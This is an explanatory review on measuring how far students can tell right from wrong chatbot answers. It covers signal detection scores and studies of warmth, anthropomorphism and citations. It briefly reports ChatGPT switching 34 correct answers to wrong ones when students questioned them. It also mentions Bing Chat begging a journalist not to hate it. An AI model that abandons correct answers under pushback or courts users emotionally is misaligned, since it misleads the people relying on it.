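Sensitivity and bias come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each answer seems more or less plausible to the student. Plausibility follows a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong answers. The curves overlap, but right answers seem more plausible on average. The student accepts every answer whose plausibility is above some threshold.

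Call the share of right answers accepted H (for "hits") and the share of wrong answers accepted F (for "false alarms"), as Berger and colleagues do. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.674, 25% becomes −0.674 and 93.75% becomes 1.534. (Spreadsheets call this function NORM.S.INV.)

Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves:

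d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For A this is 1.534 − 0.674 = 0.86, and for B it is 0.674 + 0.674 = 1.35. A student who accepted right and wrong answers equally often would score 0. B is therefore better than A at telling them apart.

Bias is the position of the bar, measured from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For A this is −½ × (1.534 + 0.674) = −1.10, and for B it is −½ × (0.674 − 0.674) = 0. A negative number means a low bar for accepting answers, so A leans towards accepting what the chatbot says, while B leans neither way. Low sensitivity suggests to a teacher that the student needs more knowledge or better checking, whereas a student with good sensitivity and an extreme bias mainly needs a better idea of how often the chatbot is right.

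Even so, A makes more correct decisions. A accepts 15 right answers and rejects one wrong one, for a total of 16, while B accepts 12 right answers and rejects three wrong ones, for a total of 15. A does better because 80% of the answers are right, so accepting an answer is usually the correct decision. A student who accepted all 20 answers without reading them would also make 16 correct decisions.

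A teacher who ranks students by correct decisions will therefore reward them for believing the chatbot. Reporting the two acceptance rates side by side avoids this. However, leaning towards acceptance is not always a fault. Berger and colleagues show that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, following it more often improves the person's results. Under the same model, B could raise the share of correct decisions from 75% to about 84% by lowering the bar to around −1.03, even though B would then accept about 64% of the wrong answers.

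Whether A or B is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A accepts three wrong answers and rejects one right one, while B accepts one wrong answer and rejects four right ones. B is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a score called F0.5, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted, and gives more weight to the first. B scores 0.88 and A scores 0.85. The score doesn't measure how much an accepted error harms learning, which researchers have studied by planting errors in a statistics tutor.

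Four wrong answers are too few to judge one student. If B had accepted one more wrong answer, B's sensitivity would have fallen to 0.67, below A's. The formula also fails when a student accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because z is then infinite. Peh and colleagues describe a usual correction, which adds one half to the number accepted and one to the number shown. This correction narrows the gap between the students, with A scoring 0.83 and B scoring 1.15. A class of 30 gives 120 decisions about wrong answers, which is enough for a rough picture of the class, provided the wrong answers cover several questions.

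### When the chatbot is right 98% of the time

Suppose A and B keep the same acceptance rates but use a better chatbot. The table gives the expected numbers per 100 answers and adds a student who accepts everything.

| Per 100 answers | A | B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot right 80% of the time** | | | |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 | 20 | 0 |
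| Correct decisions | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| **Chatbot right 98% of the time** | | | |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected | 6.1 | 24.5 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 92.4 | 75 | 98 |

Sensitivity and bias stay the same because the acceptance rates do. A is still worse than B at recognising errors, but in every 100 answers A now accepts only one more wrong answer than B, while B's caution leads B to reject about 18 more right answers than A. B does better overall only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 18 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For everyday homework with such a chatbot, a teacher might worry more about B. For a question about a medicine dose, or a concept that the rest of the course depends on, a factor of 18 may be reasonable.

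Ordinary use will rarely reveal the difference between these students, because each would have to see about 200 answers to meet four wrong ones. A test therefore has to contain more errors than students normally meet. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who sorted cases missed a larger share of their targets when the targets were rare. If students behave the same way, a test in which 20% of the answers are wrong will make them look more alert than they are in ordinary use.

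### Physics students in 2023

*Students' perceptions of using ChatGPT in a physics class* (2023), an early classroom study by Ding, Li and colleagues, shows why the two acceptance rates matter. It followed 40 students at an American university who could regain lost exam credit by using ChatGPT to discuss the questions they had got wrong. Nearly all of them were new to ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT each question, told it their original answer if it differed from ChatGPT's, and then said whether they agreed with ChatGPT and why.

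ChatGPT answered 307 of the 362 questions correctly and 55 incorrectly. The students agreed with 295 of the right answers (about 96%) and 30 of the wrong ones (about 55%). The formulas above give a sensitivity of about 1.65 and a bias of about −0.94 for the group as a whole, so the students could somewhat distinguish right answers from wrong ones but leaned strongly towards agreement. Nineteen students agreed with every answer, although the instructions warned them that ChatGPT makes mistakes and they already had the answer key.

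Ding and colleagues defined trust as the share of answers a student agreed with. This measure can't identify misplaced trust, because a student who received only right answers and agreed with them all would be in the same "Trust group" as one who accepted several errors. Students may also have agreed just to finish an assignment for credit as quickly as possible.

Of the 15 drawings of ChatGPT by students in the Trust group, 14 showed a robot or machine and one showed a human. In the other two groups, six of the 12 drawings showed a human. Some students in the Trust group drew a know-it-all computer or a magic object. This suggests that students can believe a chatbot because they see it as an infallible machine, without seeing it as a person. But 13 of the 40 students provided no usable drawing, and nobody interviewed the students about what they had drawn.

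The chats also show why asking a chatbot again doesn't count as checking. When students questioned ChatGPT's answers further, it changed 41 of them, 34 from right to wrong. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so the numbers are weak evidence about chatbots in late 2026.

### Engineering students and GPT-5.1

*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) came closer to a proper acceptance test. Deutsch and Oca first gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, screenshots of standard multiple-choice questions, 100 times each. It answered correctly in 76% of the mechanics trials and 57% of the electricity and magnetism trials. They then picked two correct solutions and two incorrect ones and asked 38 engineering students to judge whether each was correct and rate their confidence as low, medium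 or high.

| Solution by GPT-5.1 | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 cases (7.9%) and rejected right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). These rates give a sensitivity of about 2.2 and a bias of about +0.3, so the students leaned slightly towards rejection. Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect wrong solutions, but in their data the more common error was rejecting right ones.

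Most confidence ratings were high whether or not the student had judged correctly. In several of the six cases where a student accepted a wrong solution, the student's confidence was high, so a teacher could not have found those cases by looking for hesitation.

Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgments (a rank correlation of −0.36). This doesn't show that frequent users accepted more errors, because the score counts both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right solutions. The correlation also rests on a score out of four on which the average student got 3.4, so one answer could move a student a long way up or down the ranking.

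### Errors that are too obvious, warnings and no chance to check

A test can make students look careful because its errors are easy to see. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. They would thus have scored almost twice as high on a test with only four-point errors as on one with only two-point errors. In Deutsch and Oca's study, 95% of the students rejected the wrong mechanics solution. They had all studied mechanics or electricity and magnetism, and may have found the error obvious.

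The wrong answers in a test can also be too hard to spot, or harder to judge than the right answers beside them. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) asked 103 adults, about half of them students, to judge ready-made answers to trick problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though many people think it costs 10. When ChatGPT was labelled as the source, participants accepted 51% of the right answers to such problems and 54% of the wrong ones, so their sensitivity to the difference was about zero. They also accepted 99% of the right answers to easy sums. A test that took its right answers from the easy sums and its wrong answers from the trick problems would have compared 99% with 54%, making participants seem able to tell right answers from wrong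 ones.

Warnings are harder to avoid. Deutsch and Oca asked students how confident they were at detecting AI hallucinations before showing them any solutions. The question told students what to look for, which may explain why they rejected some right answers. A warning can lower F without improving sensitivity by making students reject more of everything, and a tester who counts only the errors caught will mistake this for better judgment. Peh and colleagues say such a test "rewards suspicion". To avoid giving a warning, a teacher can truthfully describe the session as a study of how students work with a chatbot, then explain the errors at the end. Students who have taken the test once will expect errors the next time, so a later test needs a comparison group that has also taken it before.

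The last fault is leaving students no way to check an answer. Deutsch and Oca told students not to use AI tools and did not record what else they consulted. Without a way to check, a student who would normally open a textbook can only guess, and the test measures what the student already knows. It is also unclear why students reject an answer when they can't look anything up. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), students obtained 20 correct solutions from chatbots, and no student accepted one as valid after a first reading. Twelve of the students had trouble following the mathematics but had not found a mistake. With a textbook and another ten minutes, some of them might have accepted the solution for a good reason.

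## What makes a chatbot seem human, and what makes students believe it

An acceptance test can show that a class believes wrong answers, but not why. A teacher who suspects that students see the chatbot as a person might make it seem less human, for example by telling it to leave out friendly remarks. This would help only if students trust the chatbot because it seems human and that trust changes how they use its answers. Researchers have tested both links, mostly with adults outside education. The results depend on whether a chatbot seems human because it seems to think or because it seems to feel.

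### Believing that it thinks and believing that it feels

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025) measured the two kinds of belief separately and compared them with what people did. They recruited adults in the United States in July and August 2024. They excluded 90 people, mostly for failing questions about what the chatbot had just advised, which left 410 participants with an average age of 47.

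In one task, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. To control the advice, the researchers actually took it from people who had done the same quiz earlier. It was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the participants were. It differed from the participant's answer on 39% of the questions, and participants switched in 58% of those cases. Switching left their accuracy practically unchanged, at 63%.

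In the other task, participants rated from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten represented intelligence: attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning and reasoning. The other ten represented experience: admiration, enjoyment, fear, guilt, happiness, hope, passion, pleasure, relief and resentment. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Each person did the two tasks in random order.

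Participants who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often. Colombatto and colleagues report a regression slope of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46), which means that someone who rated its intelligence 20 points higher would switch to its answer about 6 percentage points more often when the two disagreed. The relation is strongly supported but modest, although they call it strong. Their test statistic corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.2, so belief in its intelligence accounts for only around 4% of the differences between people in how often they took its advice.

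By contrast, participants who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT took its advice slightly less often (slope −1.04, interval −2.04 to −0.04), though the effect could be close to zero. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs of a reliable system, and may expect an emotional system to be volatile or biased on factual questions.

This is a correlation, since nobody changed what the participants believed. People who often take a chatbot's advice might come to think it intelligent as a result. Participants gave similar intelligence ratings whether they rated ChatGPT before the quiz (58) or after it (60), which is weak evidence against this explanation. The result also fits the survey of students in southwest China, in which perceived intelligence accounted for the link between social anxiety and trust.

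Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) came closer to a causal test in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* by changing the chatbot. Their 115 participants, recruited from the University of Southern California and the surrounding area, averaged about 21 years old. Each talked to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 about one assigned topic: biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

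For 58 of the participants, written instructions independently varied the chatbot's warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability and coherence). Each trait was minimal, moderate or maximal, which gave nine combinations. Each participant met every combination twice and rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after each pair of exchanges.

| Change in the chatbot | Perceived human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
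| Warmth, minimal to medium | +1.02 | +0.54 |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence, minimal to medium | No significant effect | +1.97 |
| Competence, minimal to maximal | No significant effect | +2.31 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence did not. Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Making a chatbot less warm could therefore make it seem much less human while reducing trust only a little.

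Most of the gain in trust came from raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to medium. Raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.34, and raising warmth from medium to maximal added almost nothing. Students rarely use a chatbot that seems incoherent, so the large effect of competence is probably weak evidence of how they choose between two good products.

The other 57 participants encountered a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone thinks or feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. Both made the chatbot seem more human, but only cognitive empathy raised trust (by about half a point) and made the chatbot seem more competent. Participants may therefore have trusted the chatbot more when it understood their problem because this made it seem competent. Warmth also raised perceived competence a little (by 0.40), which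 may explain part of its small effect on trust.

The topic of conversation also affected how human the chatbot seemed. In the group where the chatbot's warmth and competence varied, participants who discussed relationships or lifestyle rated its human-likeness at 4.09, compared with 3.32 for those who discussed biology or history. Trust did not differ significantly. A teacher might expect students to see a chatbot as more of a person when they ask about a quarrel than about cells, but not to trust it more.

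Kadambi and colleagues measured trust only by asking participants to report it. They did not test whether participants would accept a wrong answer about biology, so their experiment shows what makes a chatbot seem trustworthy, but not what people then do.

### Conversational tone and warm wrong answers

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether tone makes false answers to health questions more believable, using a preregistered online experiment with 477 people. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. They picked one question from a list, and the assistant replied with false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

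Participants were randomly assigned to receive the false information in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. Those who got the highly conversational version found it more credible, even when the claim was absurd. Because the assignment was random, the style caused the difference. This is good evidence that seeming human makes a chatbot more believable, although "conversational" covers more than seeming human. Sundar points out that a conversational reply seems tailored because it addresses the person's specific question, and people may assume that a tailored reply is well informed.

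Liao and Sundar explain the effect by the "negative machine heuristic", the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. They suggest that a conversational chatbot doesn't bring this rule to mind, so people become less wary. However, in an earlier conference abstract on an experiment with the same design and number of participants, they instead attributed the effect to social presence, the sense that somebody is there. The effect of tone on credibility is therefore better established than the reason for it.

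Every answer in this experiment was false, so it cannot show whether a conversational tone makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The tone may just make people believe every answer a little more. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, included both right and wrong answers and let people check them.

The study's 199 participants, whose average age was 46, answered six multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, though many sources name Asian elephants. The chatbot answered three questions correctly, chosen at random, and the other three incorrectly. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.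 The researchers had hoped to use questions that chatbots were known to get wrong, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so they wrote five of the six themselves, using facts on which sources conflict.

One of the study's two variables was the chatbot's tone. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but with emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants agreed with its wrong answers more often (p = .030). In the statistical model, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing, so a person who would agree with half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would agree with about two thirds of the warm one's.

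Warmth seems to have made people in Yazan and colleagues' study readier to accept any answer from the chatbot, right or wrong. This is a change in bias, and there is no sign that warmth made them worse at spotting errors. When the chatbot was right, warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.9, almost the same as when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth amplifies overreliance, their term for accepting wrong answers, and stress that the effect was significant only for those answers. But the effect for right answers narrowly missed significance (p = .057), and a difference in significance doesn't show that two effects of nearly equal size differ.

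Warmth also had no significant effect on how often participants answered correctly. This is possible because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Participants found both chatbots friendly, and the difference in tone was fairly small. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

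Only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them counted it as a reason not to. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite its "very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influences people's trust without their noticing. If they are right, a teacher who asks students whether a friendly tone sways them will learn very little about whether it does.

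### What people hear about chatbots

Students also form ideas about chatbots from advertisements, news stories and teachers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* tested how such messages shape people's ideas, using three videos of under five minutes each. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. Three groups each watched one video, and a fourth watched none.

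In November 2024, 470 people rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, both for cognitive capacities such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). They also rated language models as more human-like (2.62 against 2.15). But they trusted what language models write the least (4.31), while those who had seen the tool video trusted it the most (4.77).

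A new group of 604 people watched the same videos, or none, in August 2025, and most of the effects on belief appeared again. These participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of written replies from an invented chatbot called Theta. The share of their answers that matched Theta's hardly differed between the groups:

- 76.6% after the companion video
- 75.1% after the machine video
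- 74.4% after the tool video
- 75.8% with no video

These results are compatible with those of Colombatto and colleagues. The five-minute companion video made people think that language models were more intelligent but did not measurably increase their reliance on Theta, apparently because it changed their beliefs too little. It raised ratings of cognitive capacities by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale. If advice-taking rises with these ratings as steeply as it did in Colombatto and colleagues' study, the video should raise it by about 3 percentage points. The figures above are uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

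The machine video did make a difference when Theta contradicted itself. In one reply, Theta said that divers could visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there was completely banned. Participants relied less on inconsistent replies, and those who had watched the machine video relied on them least. They agreed with 87% of the consistent replies and 57% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants. A lesson on how language models produce text might have a similar effect, but students would probably still miss an error in a fluent and consistent explanation. Across all groups, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%).

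Using Theta also weakened some of the beliefs that the videos had encouraged. After the companion video, people who had already worked through the questions rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not yet done so. However, Theta was an unusually poor chatbot, since half of its replies were wrong and half were inconsistent. A good chatbot might have strengthened the same beliefs.

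Calling a chatbot a companion sends a stronger message than describing it with human verbs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such verbs. Participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and products. Half read a version with human-like wording, which said, for example, that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them", with the information otherwise the same.

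Before and after reading, participants gave their views on questions such as who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether AI will match human teachers. Across the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, the prediction about teachers. A further group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI and became clearly more negative about its effect on society, which shows that the method could detect changes of opinion. The study had 815 participants in total.

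Hou and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted or accepted a chatbot's answers, though they cite an earlier study in which describing AI products in human terms had no overall effect on trust. Banning the phrase "the AI thinks" in a school is therefore unlikely to achieve much, at least at first. Hearing such phrases every day for years might have an effect that cannot be seen in a single reading session.

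### Whether trust changes what people do

People who say they trust a chatbot tend to follow its advice. At the end of their experiment, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice, both on the countries and in general. Both answers correlated with how often participants had taken the advice, at 0.58 for trust in its advice on the countries and 0.41 for general trust.

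Participants answered these questions afterwards, and a person who has just changed nine answers to match ChatGPT's has good reason to say that they trust it. As in the study of Python problems, the trust they report may therefore be a result of reliance as well as a cause of it.

Belief in consciousness shows how far reported trust and behaviour can diverge. Before the 20 mental states, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to rate whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences. About 43% gave the lowest possible rating and the other 57% allowed at least some possibility, though half of all participants gave 6 or less out of 100. The correlations with this rating shrink as the question gets closer to what people actually did:

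| What it was compared with | Correlation with belief in consciousness |
|---|---|
| Reported trust in ChatGPT's advice in general | 0.25 |
| Reported trust in its advice on the countries | 0.11 |
| How often the participant took the advice | −0.10 |

The last figure is too small to establish a negative link. But the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one, which is strong evidence that people who saw ChatGPT as conscious did not take more of its advice.

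Colombatto and colleagues explain that belief in ChatGPT's consciousness was not linked to taking its advice because it combines belief in its experience with belief in its intelligence. Participants who credited ChatGPT with consciousness also credited it with more experience and, less strongly, with more intelligence. Those who believed more in its intelligence tended to take more advice, while those who believed more in its experience tended to take less, so the two tendencies could cancel out.

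This does not explain why the same people reported more trust in general. One reason may be that general trust covers much more than questions about populations. A person who thinks that ChatGPT has feelings might value its advice on a friendship and still doubt that it knows whether Colombia is larger than Germany. Colombatto and colleagues expect emotional capacities to matter more for personal advice. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on every scale, which produces a correlation between any two ratings but not between a rating and a decision. Repeating the experiment with personal questions would help to decide between these explanations. If the type of question matters, people who believe ChatGPT is conscious should then take more of its advice.

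Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika fit the same pattern, crediting ChatGPT with more consciousness than other participants did but taking less of its advice. How often people used ordinary chatbots was not significantly related to either. Teachers who worry most about students with AI friends may therefore overlook students who regard ChatGPT as a very good encyclopedia and may be more likely to take its advice.

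In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who trusted chatbots more agreed more often with both right and wrong answers. When checking an answer, they visited fewer websites but sent more messages to the chatbot that had given it, as if the chatbot could confirm its own answer. Here too, the researchers asked about trust after the task, although they meant to measure general attitude.

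Participants' judgment of the chatbot's competence on the particular question was an even better predictor. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer. This helped them avoid wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones, so they were poor judges of which questions it could handle. They rated difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had just disagreed with the chatbot.

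Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. They checked no more often when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and visiting more websites did not make them more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that many stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. But the questions were unusually hard to check because the researchers had chosen facts on which websites disagree, whereas a student who looks up the formula for a pendulum will usually find the same one everywhere.

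Liao and Sundar approached checking from the other direction and asked whether it lowers trust. Besides varying the tone of the health assistant, they assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- **No verification option.** Participants saw only the reply.
- **A cue.** A small icon warned that the information might be incorrect.
- **A required check.** Participants had to click a verification button before they could go on.
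- **An optional check.** Participants could click the button if they wanted to.

The buttons let people see whether evidence supported the reply. According to McVerry, the warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. People who checked the information were also less likely to believe the false claims.

Clicking may not have made people sceptical, because those with the optional button chose whether to use it. People who already doubted the assistant were probably more likely to click, and they would have rated it lower anyway. Yazan and colleagues found that people with less trust in chatbots checked other sources more, which makes this a serious possibility. The required button avoids the problem because people were assigned it at random, so comparing that whole group with the group that had no button would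 show the effect of checking. But McVerry reports the people who clicked as one group, whichever button they had. The finding about the warning icon is more reliable because nobody chose whether to see it, and it gives teachers reason not to rely on the similar small print in many chatbots.

### The cues one at a time

The most detailed list of features that make text chatbots seem human comes from DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. They collected 395 chatbot replies from 50 sources, including news articles, research papers and social media posts, and sorted the human-like expressions in them into 19 types. These include expressions of intelligence ("I understand your interest"), identity ("I'm Pi"), emotion, intention, vulnerability and agreeableness.

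The list shows what can make a reply seem human, but DeVrio and colleagues did not test how much each type contributes to that impression or whether any type affects trust. They also looked for replies that somebody had described as human-like or harmful, so dramatic examples are common. In one, Microsoft's Bing Chat begged a journalist not to hate it, which a homework chatbot is unlikely to do with a student.

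Together, the list and the experiments suggest that some human-like expressions affect belief more than others. "I understand" and "I remember" imply that the chatbot is intelligent, while "I'm so excited for you" implies that it has feelings. Taking a chatbot's advice was associated with seeing it as intelligent, but not with seeing it as having feelings. A designer who removes the emojis but leaves "I've thought carefully about this" may therefore make the chatbot seem less human without making students less ready to accept its errors. This is an inference from separate studies, and testing it would require an experiment that changes one kind of expression at a time.

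Seeming human and being believed are different, and hedging is the clearest example. DeVrio and colleagues count phrases such as "not quite sure" as human-like because they suggest a speaker who knows the limits of their knowledge. They add that the same phrases may help people avoid relying on wrong answers. A chatbot that hedges could therefore seem more like a person but be believed less.

| Cue | Does it make a chatbot seem human? | Does it make people trust or follow it? |
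|---|---|---|
| First person ("I think") | DeVrio and colleagues list it as a contributor, without measuring its effect | None of the experiments in this section varied it alone |
| Name | Also on their list, also unmeasured | Colombatto and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had cues such as a name, but none of the chatbot experiments here varied a name alone |
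| Voice | A voice can be enough, according to Epley | The same research on cars includes voices; the chatbots in these experiments replied in text |
| Warmth | Yes, by up to 1.3 points out of 7 (Kadambi and colleagues) | Reported trust rose by up to 0.6 points; agreement with wrong answers rose, with no significant effect on checking (Yazan and colleagues) |
| Confidence | Hedging can make a reply seem more human | None of these experiments varied it alone |
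| Length | Unclear | None of these experiments varied it alone |

The evidence on warmth is the best in the table, but it does not isolate the effect of warmth. Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot added an opening and a closing sentence to each answer, so its answers were probably longer as well as friendlier. The research on cars has a similar weakness, because a car that speaks may seem cleverer as well as more human, and passengers might trust it for either reason.

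A teacher or designer can find out which cue matters for a particular class by changing one feature and keeping the facts, length and everything else the same. Two versions of the same answers, one with "I" and one without, are enough for the acceptance test described earlier. Researchers have tested uncertain wording and shorter answers this way as possible remedies. Citations need separate treatment because, unlike a friendly greeting, they give students something to check.

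## How citations and claimed sources change trust

A chatbot can claim support for an answer by linking to a web page, naming a book or paper, writing "studies show", or speaking as an expert, perhaps because a teacher or software company has told it to act as a physics teacher. Students may find any of these reassuring, but a link or a named book or paper gives them much more to check than the other two.

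| Claimed source | What checking it can show | What it shows unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A link | Whether the page exists and contains the claim | Only that the chatbot attached an address |
| A named book or paper | The same, though it may take a library search or a subscription | Only that the chatbot produced a title and some names |
| "Studies show" | Nothing, until the chatbot names a study | Nothing |
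| A role, such as physics teacher | At most, that somebody chose the role | Nothing about whether the answer is right |

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that a pendulum's weight doesn't affect its swing. If it links to a university's lecture notes, the student can check them for the claim in a minute or two. If it writes "As a physics teacher, I can tell you" instead, the student has no source to check. A real teacher's title is some evidence that the claim is right, but a chatbot that claims to be a teacher has no qualifications.

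### What citations add to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether people trust a chatbot's answer more when it has citations. (This is a different Ding from the one who studied physics students.) In March 2024 they recruited 303 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant asked ten questions of their own choice, received answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

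The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Each citation was a small number after the answer, and holding the mouse over it showed a web address. Some participants got random citations, taken from the answers to other people's questions. Others got valid ones, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer, so even these were not ChatGPT's sources.

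Answers without citations received an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between no citations and one was significant, but the difference between one and five was not.

After allowing for differences such as age and education, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, and random ones by only 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they did not test the 0.13 increase on its own. The spread of the ratings suggests a standard error of about 0.11, so the true difference could easily be zero. They also analysed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all these results look more certain than they are.

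*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence that bad citations can raise trust as much as good ones. Li and Aral had a representative sample of 4,927 American adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, on subjects such as gun control and vaccination. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The links had a larger effect on people with less education.

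Neither experiment tested whether citations make people accept more wrong answers. But if real and fake links add the same amount of trust, students who don't open them will probably accept any answer with a link more readily, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the terms of the acceptance test, this would be a change in bias but not in sensitivity.

The extra trust that citations create can be useful when it helps a student accept a correct answer. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that analyses data and links each claim to the data behind it. In an online experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than without any explanation.

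### Who checks, and why

Ding and colleagues' participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.77%), and 42.1% of those who saw citations checked at least once. Checking meant only holding the mouse over the citation number to see the address, so these figures are weak evidence of how many would have read the page. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people checked at least one, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. Some of that difference may be because five numbers are easier to touch by accident.

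Ding and colleagues based their experiment on two theories. According to the principle of social proof, people judge what is right partly by what others do or endorse. A citation suggests that someone else supports the answer, so it should raise trust. The second theory is the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust as the absence of monitoring. A car owner who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't stay to watch the repair. People who trust an answer should therefore check its citations less.

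The support for social proof is weak. Five citations did not earn clearly more trust than one, as they should have if people treated each citation as another endorsement. Ding and colleagues suggest that a single citation may be enough to satisfy people. People may also find a citation reassuring because they *could* check it, which has little to do with endorsement. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

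The results fit Baier's theory better, because participants who checked more gave lower trust ratings. But this does not show that distrust made them check. Participants chose whether to check, as people did with the optional verification button in Liao and Sundar's experiment, and they could do so before giving their rating. They may have trusted the answer less because the address they saw looked irrelevant, or an odd answer may have led them both to check it and to rate it lower.

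When people checked an answer's random citations, they gave it an average trust rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the benefit of having a citation, or the people who checked may already have been doubtful. Checking a random citation did not lower people's trust in later answers, so a student who catches one bad source may not become warier of the next.

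Li and Aral found that people with greater trust in AI search clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. They may have clicked to read further, whereas a doubtful person clicks to check the answer. A teacher who only counts clicks in a log cannot tell these two motives apart. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would need to randomly choose who has to open the sources.

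### How often the sources hold up

The risk of not checking depends on how often chatbots' citations are wrong. A citation can be wrong because the source does not exist, or because it exists but does not support the claim.

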